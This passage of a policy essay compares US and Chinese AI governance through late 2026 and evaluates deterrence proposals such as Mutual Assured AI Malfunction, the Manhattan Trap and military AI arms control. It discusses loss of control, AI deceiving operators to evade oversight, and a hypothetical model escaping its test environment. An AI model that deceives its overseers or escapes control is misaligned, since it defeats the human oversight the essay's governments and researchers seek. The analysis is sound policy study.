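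The shortage of chips could still explain Chinese conduct that seems to reflect temperament. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Chinese government's main AI plan of August 2025 supports this conclusion, since it set targets for spreading AI through the economy but none for building the most powerful model. Chinese leaders may prefer useful applications, but a government whose companies cannot buy enough chips has good reason to emphasise applications anyway.

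Chinese commentators, by contrast, generally agree that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent gave this view some support when he said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply.

### Who can stop a release

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information but no power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

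Seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration took a stronger role than Biden had. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI, its main competitor, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

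A company that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will probably treat the next request as an order. But outsiders know little about how officials decide, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is gentler. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether anyone will enforce them. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main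 bills on frontier AI. Some states have gone further. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

China has had binding national rules for longer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

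A standard published in February 2024 set out how to carry out the assessment:

- The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

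The last requirement keeps companies from passing the test with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

The Chinese authorities enforce these rules. Shanghai and Beijing were still announcing newly registered services between June and September 2026, according to notices listed by Yicai in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

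The United States and China started from different ideas of what needs controlling. Biden's order covered a company training an extremely powerful model, even if only its own researchers used it, but not a company putting a modest chatbot online. The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public, so they cover the chatbot and exempt the internal model.

Since June 2026 the two governments have become more alike in that both now intervene before some models reach the public. The US administration had been the loudest advocate of leaving AI companies alone, but it can't have held that belief very deeply if it gave it up within a year and a half. An election can't explain the change either, because the same president was in office throughout. The most likely cause is growing fear of what the models could do, though politics within the administration may have affected which company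 it restricted first. Its choice of tool was more traditional. Washington restrained an American company with export controls, which were designed to keep technology from foreign rivals.

### Which dangers official documents name

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of which AI risks concern the United States and China. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and corporate documents, roughly two-thirds of them Chinese, and coded individual passages by risk. They read the documents in the original languages and left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each side told its own public. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, they found strong overlap on the need for users to be able to learn how a system works.

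This is good evidence that American and Chinese specialists have similar worries, but weaker evidence about government policy. Many of the American passages came from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, and company papers made up much of the collection. It is also easy to agree that AI should be reliable. The two governments differ more clearly on loss of control, misuse and political content.

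**Loss of control.** Biden's executive order listed the ability to evade human oversight through deception as one sign of a dangerous model. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into controlling AI systems but focused far more on winning the AI race. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Chinese officials have been more consistent. In October 2023, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. A safety framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 did not rule out future systems that would copy themselves, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Xi repeated the point to Trump in Washington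 in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November.

But neither framework is binding, and the 31 risks in the compulsory assessment do not include loss of control. They cover political content, discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights and inaccurate answers. A Chinese company can therefore pass without showing that its model won't deceive its operators. The Chinese government has warned about loss of control more consistently than the American one, but it does not yet require companies to address that risk in order to register.

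The two governments are closest on misuse. Biden's order and Trump's plan both named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second Chinese framework also warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make such weapons. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the September summit, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Each government also suspects the other of misusing AI. In November, Bessent justified the American lead partly as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said people were using in cyberattacks.

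**Political content.** The Chinese government treats politically unwelcome output as a safety problem and tests for it before registration. A company that fails cannot legally offer its service to the public. The United States has no such test for public services, but Trump ordered in July 2025 that federal agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An American company that does not meet that standard loses the federal government as a customer.

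Competition also led Chinese regulators to relax their rules on content, the area that the party cares about most. Their draft of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that output was true and accurate, which would have slowed them down. By July the regulators required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and they had exempted internal research.

### Human control of nuclear launch

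On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The commitment required little change in US policy, since the Pentagon had already stated in 2022 that a human would remain involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. China's leader had not publicly made this promise before.

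The Lima statement is narrower than the Pentagon's policy because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and most of the danger may come before that decision. A leader deciding whether to launch on warning has only minutes. If an AI system has sorted the sensor data and estimated a 95 percent chance that the attack is real, the leader is formally in control but has little time to question the estimate. The statement does not prevent this, and neither government has offered a way to check what the other's command system does.

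Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is uncertain because Dead Hand may never have entered service, but the reasoning is sound and applies to China. A larger and better protected arsenal gives Beijing less reason to automate retaliation. But the Pentagon says in its annual reports that China is preparing to launch on warning, which would give its leaders less time to decide and therefore more reason to automate.

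In November 2026 Bessent described what sounded like a much broader promise. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the others might not. Requiring humans to be involved is also weaker than requiring them to be in control.

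The Chinese account does not confirm any of the three versions. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the 2024 statement is the firmer commitment until both governments publish the same wording.

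The Lima statement on nuclear launch fits structural convergence, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. It also fits a cultural explanation, because the Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding its own army and might be expected to distrust a computer as much as an independent general. But Soviet leaders liked central control just as much, and their engineers still designed Dead Hand. The statement therefore doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

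### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions. The Biden administration never held a second round.

The talks resumed in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework, while the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

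The leaders also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, this phrase means a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Washington and Beijing now apply it to their whole relationship, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they define it differently. It also points out that the new Board of Trade seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

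On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry later said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the "first dialogue" on AI there, as part of the trade consultations, in a statement carried by Wallstreetcn in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. However, the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, led by diplomats and national security staff. Having tariff negotiators lead the 2026 talks was a significant change.

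Later that week Trump received Xi in Washington. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use it, which is another reason to be careful with agreements that only one side reports.

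On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, they listed the events that required a warning, such as an unexplained detonation. Without a similar list for AI, an American official who learns that a model has escaped its test environment must decide alone whether telling Beijing is required or would be an unauthorised disclosure.

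The governments had promised the next dialogue for November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming. In that piece, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chip controls remained in dispute throughout. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported no settlement over AI chips at Shenzhen, and analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new American curbs would test the improved relationship. Bessent's own record shows the mixture of motives. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).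 On 9 September Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quoted him saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Less than two weeks later he was leading the American side of the talks on reducing AI's dangers.

### Culture, politics or position

| Matter | Pattern by December 2026 | Statements or enforcement? | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
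| Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | Similar | Mostly statements | The same technology |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Similar | Statements | The same danger |
| State intervention before release | Converging since June 2026 | Enforcement in both | More capable models |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Converging | An agreement with no known use | The same danger |
| Control of political content | Different | Enforcement in China | One-party rule |
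| Binding national rules | Different | Enforcement in China, pressure and promises in the US | American domestic politics |
| Support for global rules | Different | Statements | China's position behind the US |
| Emphasis on loss of control | Different since 2025 | Statements | The views of individual leaders |

Control of political content is the most plausible example of cultural influence. The party censored print and broadcasting long before it regulated chatbots, and its 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, already addressed the same problem. But this habit isn't strategic culture, because it concerns speech rather than the use of force. It also serves an obvious political purpose, much as the official belief in nuclear victory served the Soviet party. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's older culture but has no such rule, which suggests that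 the party's need to stay in power matters more than anything Chinese officials inherited from before 1949.

The United States lacks a binding national law for more ordinary reasons: Congress is divided, the industry lobbies hard, and each president can cancel his predecessor's orders. The country has long licensed nuclear power plants and approved medicines before sale, so any deep-rooted American dislike of licensing is at most selective. That dislike may explain why officials kept the word "voluntary" for a system in which they could make a company withdraw its models.

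The two countries' relative positions in AI best explain their disagreement over global rules. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi announced his 2023 initiative the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It called for international governance and condemned technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. China's Action Plan for global AI governance, published in July 2025, similarly combined risk testing and emergency response with wider access to computing infrastructure. These proposals are reasonable, but a country short of chips would also have an interest in making them.

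Domestic politics complicates this explanation. The United States had the same lead in AI under Biden as under Trump, but the Biden administration was much friendlier to international AI agreements. It supported the UN resolution on safe AI in 2024 and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which China also signed. The US lead therefore made it easier for Washington to reject global rules but did not force it to.

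The record on loss of control is too short to show which explanation is right. The US emphasis changed with the president, which points to domestic politics. China's has stayed much the same, but Xi has been in power and China has been behind the United States the whole time. The consistency could therefore reflect a lasting Chinese attitude, Xi's personal opinion or China's interest in having the United States slow down, since any of these would lead to the same speeches.

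The time limits that helped with the Soviet cases don't help here, because the oldest Chinese rules on generative AI are little more than three years old. Neither country has opened the records that would show what its officials privately believe. Such evidence about Soviet doctrine emerged only during and after the Soviet collapse.

The most useful evidence would come from a change in one condition while the others stayed the same. If Chinese companies obtained enough chips and took the lead in AI models while Xi was still in power, his government would have less reason to want limits on the leading country. Continued support for global rules would then count against the explanation that China supports them because it is behind, especially if Beijing accepted limits that delayed its own companies' releases. If a new Chinese leader inherited the chip shortage but stopped warning about loss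 of control, that would instead suggest that Xi's personal influence explained the warnings.

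## Proposals that apply nuclear deterrence and arms control to AI

Researchers have proposed arrangements between the United States and China that would need far more agreement than a channel for reporting AI incidents. Under some proposals, each government would threaten to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, while under others, both would limit their AI work and check on each other. All of these proposals depend on assumptions about how the rival thinks.

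### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and a colleague defended it that September, in Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

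1. A state starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival, because the leader might learn to disable their nuclear weapons or might lose control of what it builds. For deterrence to work, both sides must recognise the same threshold.
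3. The rivals find out what is happening, through spying or agreed inspections. They must detect the breach in time to act.
4. They sabotage the project, beginning with covert interference. If that fails, they move up an escalation ladder to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI. The state under attack must see the early steps as limited, or it may respond with something much worse.
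5. The leader stops or turns to safer methods. If it had foreseen all this, it would not have started.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

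*Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as pre-emption rather than retaliation, but a state would attack months before its rival had a usable weapon, which is closer to preventive war.

### Comparison with limited nuclear options

The escalation ladder closely resembles the theory behind Schlesinger's limited nuclear options. In both, a government starts small and leaves its opponent something to lose and time to reconsider.

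| What has to happen | American limited options, 1974 | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the threshold | A Soviet attack, which nobody could mistake for normal activity | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach gradually |
| The responding side detects a breach | Radars, satellites and troops in contact with the enemy | Spies, satellites and perhaps inspectors |
| The opponent sees that the response is limited | Few warheads, selected targets and a message to Moscow | Minor sabotage before anything larger |
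| The opponent prefers to stop | He wants to save his surviving cities | He gives up the project or changes its methods |

MAIM is in one respect less demanding for a frightened leader, because a corrupted training run kills nobody and the victim can take days to decide what to do. But Schlesinger never had to persuade Moscow that a missile attack was serious. Snyder's warning that Soviet commanders might not observe American limits concerned only the response, whereas under MAIM the two sides could also disagree about whether anything had happened that called for a response.

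### The threshold and how to detect it

Wildeford and Delaney's first objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) is that a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added in *Refining MAIM*, published the same month, that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so a company could cross a rival's red line unintentionally. Rendall and colleagues point out that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A Chinese analyst would therefore have to decide when an American company's heavily automated research had become fully automated.

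Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a government gives up little by leaving a rival's power grid alone in peacetime, while AI companies have commercial reasons to move closer to the line every month by automating more of their research. A vague line is therefore much less likely to restrain them.

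Whether rivals could detect a recursion depends partly on how long it would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, while Abecassis thinks it could plausibly happen too fast for rivals to detect and respond to it. Even the slower estimate leaves little time for two governments to develop similar ideas. The Soviet General Staff was fast by Cold War standards when it began adding a limited nuclear phase to its plans two years after NSDM-242.

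*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them, and that governments could improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it needs inspectors to see, and it won't get inspectors until the threat has worked. He thinks the government would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which looks more like blackmail.

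### Whether limited sabotage would stay limited

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would carry out the threat. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Most people also regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war, so governments would have to change their view of both.

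Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They also say that if all other communication fails, early acts of sabotage would show that a state had crossed a line. The same essay says MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. These two claims about sabotage are hard to reconcile. Deniable sabotage is safer for the saboteur, but engineers may blame a ruined training run on a faulty chip, and a president who doesn't know who attacked him cannot tell what they want him to stop.

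The upper steps of the ladder have the opposite problem, because everyone would notice them. Danilevich's package of eight missiles was small by Soviet standards, but two of them would have landed in the United States. Similarly, a Chinese planner might consider one data centre in Virginia a modest target, chosen to avoid casualties, while an American president might see a missile attack on his country. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

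Sabotage might also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 5. If it expects sabotage to succeed 90 percent of the time, it still expects a net gain of 5, and it would stop only if it put the chance above 95 percent. If each successful attack also did 20 worth of damage to the rest of the country, the government would expect a net loss of 13 and would probably stop. Abecassis argues more generally that sabotage that only delays a project is too weak to deter, and that a threat strong enough to deter has to include wider and more dangerous attacks.

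He has some evidence that sabotage would only delay AI projects. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar but more pessimistic conclusion. They expect a deterrence regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build, and they think eventual escalation is quite plausible. But they argue that racing also risks escalation,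 and that deterrence would at least give researchers more time to work on safety. Delay seems to be the best argument for MAIM, and it is a much more modest one than the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests.

### Vulnerable data centres and alert Chinese analysts

MAIM also needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state protected them this way anyway and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. The ABM Treaty similarly kept each country's missiles able to reach the other. But Soviet leaders signed it largely because their interceptors did not work well, and they never accepted vulnerability as a principle. Protecting a data centre is easier than intercepting a thousand warheads, and companies have an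 ordinary reason to do it, because the measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. Rivals could easily mistake such protection for belligerence, just as each side in the Cold War misread the other's missile silos.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main assumption about China is that its analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, which they write "we should assume". Team B would have called this mirror-imaging, but it could still be right. McNamara assumed that Moscow would reason as he did, and this predicted Soviet behaviour on missile defence fairly well. But Hendrycks and Khoja need Chinese leaders to believe in an intelligence recursion, recognise one from outside, and be willing to risk war over it, whereas McNamara needed Soviet leaders to understand only that they had to be able to retaliate. Abecassis asks for research on how the United States and China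 differ in strategic culture and tolerance of risk, which would be sensible to do before relying on Hendrycks and Khoja's assumption.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from much the same premises and reach a different conclusion. The case for an American race to superintelligence, they argue, assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. If both assumptions hold, racing is dangerous for three reasons:

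- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. They might even think they could keep the war limited.
- An advantage that large would require AI to improve extremely fast, and that is when developers are most likely to lose control of it.
- The few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end democracy at home.

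Secrecy does not solve the problem, because China keeps up if it can steal the research and has a stronger reason to attack if it cannot.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how rational governments could still race to build superintelligence. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, though it would have no reason to do so if it were confident that China would hold back.

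They call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did. Their payoffs can be used to work out how much trust restraint requires. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets $w$ and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ should do the same if

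$$10p > wp + (1-p), \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{11-w}.$$

| Value of winning alone ($w$) | Confidence in the rival that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so they evidently meant to assign these payoffs the other way round. With $w$ at 2, even a rather suspicious government should hold back, and they conclude that inspection need not be perfect and that enforcement would probably be unnecessary.

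But the result depends heavily on $w$, which depends on what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why winning alone should be worth little. Rendall and colleagues, however, quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who means that may put $w$ above 10, and then inspection cannot help. Inspection would also fail if Washington only thought that Beijing held this view. Soviet and American leaders shared a fear of nuclear war, which is the kind of common understanding Katzke and Futerman hope for, yet Soviet officers still thought equality was unsafe and wanted superiority.

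Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if companies learned to spread training across many sites. But the largest data centres also train commercial models, which is a more immediate problem. If Abecassis is right about how broadly those models improve, inspectors could not easily separate the two purposes.

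### Arms control and shared safety research

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) limit their proposal to AI that armed forces use. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They acknowledge that it may be too early for a treaty. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits, and research into whether governments could monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI.

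Fujimoto and Benz consider verification the most serious obstacle. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a legal SS-25 by measuring neutrons, and experts from both countries could check the result. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model will start a war or deceive its operators. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a warning, because decades of talks have failed to give it a formal inspection system. Biological research has both civilian and military uses, and private laboratories do much of it. Monitoring only military computers would avoid some of these difficulties, but a company can train a model in a commercial data centre and then give the army a copy.

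Fujimoto and Benz's proposal depends little on what the rival believes. They suggest that each country should want its adversary to keep people in control of weapons, even if it distrusts those people. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Americans had an interest in having him there, whatever they thought of Soviet strategy.

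Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for steps that require little agreement. They warn of three dangers in a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They doubt that a state would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, though they accept that a visible intelligence explosion might change that. They think American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one. Their preferred remedy is research into AI safety, which one country could do alone and then share. Each state has a reason to give its safety methods away, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told Moscow about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

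This proposal assumes only that Chinese leaders would rather keep control of their own AI than lose it, a much safer assumption than the one behind MAIM. It still has drawbacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technologies took close technical contact and great trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. It also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety could increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

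### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, draw one such lesson from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

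Competition might eventually produce that shared idea, as it produced similar nuclear plans in Moscow and Washington. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make this less likely.

Nuclear weapons have few uses, so the US and Soviet governments, with their large arsenals, faced much the same decisions about targets and timing. AI is a general-purpose technology that governments want for factories, medicine, censorship and war, so two countries with equally good models can have quite different goals for them. Their strategies are therefore less likely to converge. Limits on AI would also require governments to give up more, because a cap on training would affect hospitals as well as armies.

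Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Companies can copy a competitor's product quickly, which makes the two countries' models more likely to converge. The countries' policies of restraint are less likely to converge, because each government would have to control its own companies and the two have different means of doing so. Companies may also work against restraint. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the American story of an AI race comes from the technology industry.

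Convergence is also less likely because AI is hard to measure. In Waltz's theory, states copy whatever works for the most successful power, so they need to know which power that is. Moscow and Washington could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so in 1972 they could agree that they were roughly equal. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals may disagree about how AI affects the balance of power and could go to war, each expecting to win.

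Loss of control has no close nuclear equivalent. The nearest is an accidental launch, but as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a nuclear weapon is inert until somebody uses it. An AI system that escaped its developers could harm the country that built it as much as any other. This gives both governments the same reason for caution, whatever their history or politics, so of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, it is the most likely to make their policies converge. But they would first have to believe in the danger, and no experiment has yet settled whether people could control a superintelligence in the way that a single test in 1945 proved the atomic bomb worked. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves feared that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and if both governments did so, their policies would converge on taking the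 risk instead of on caution.
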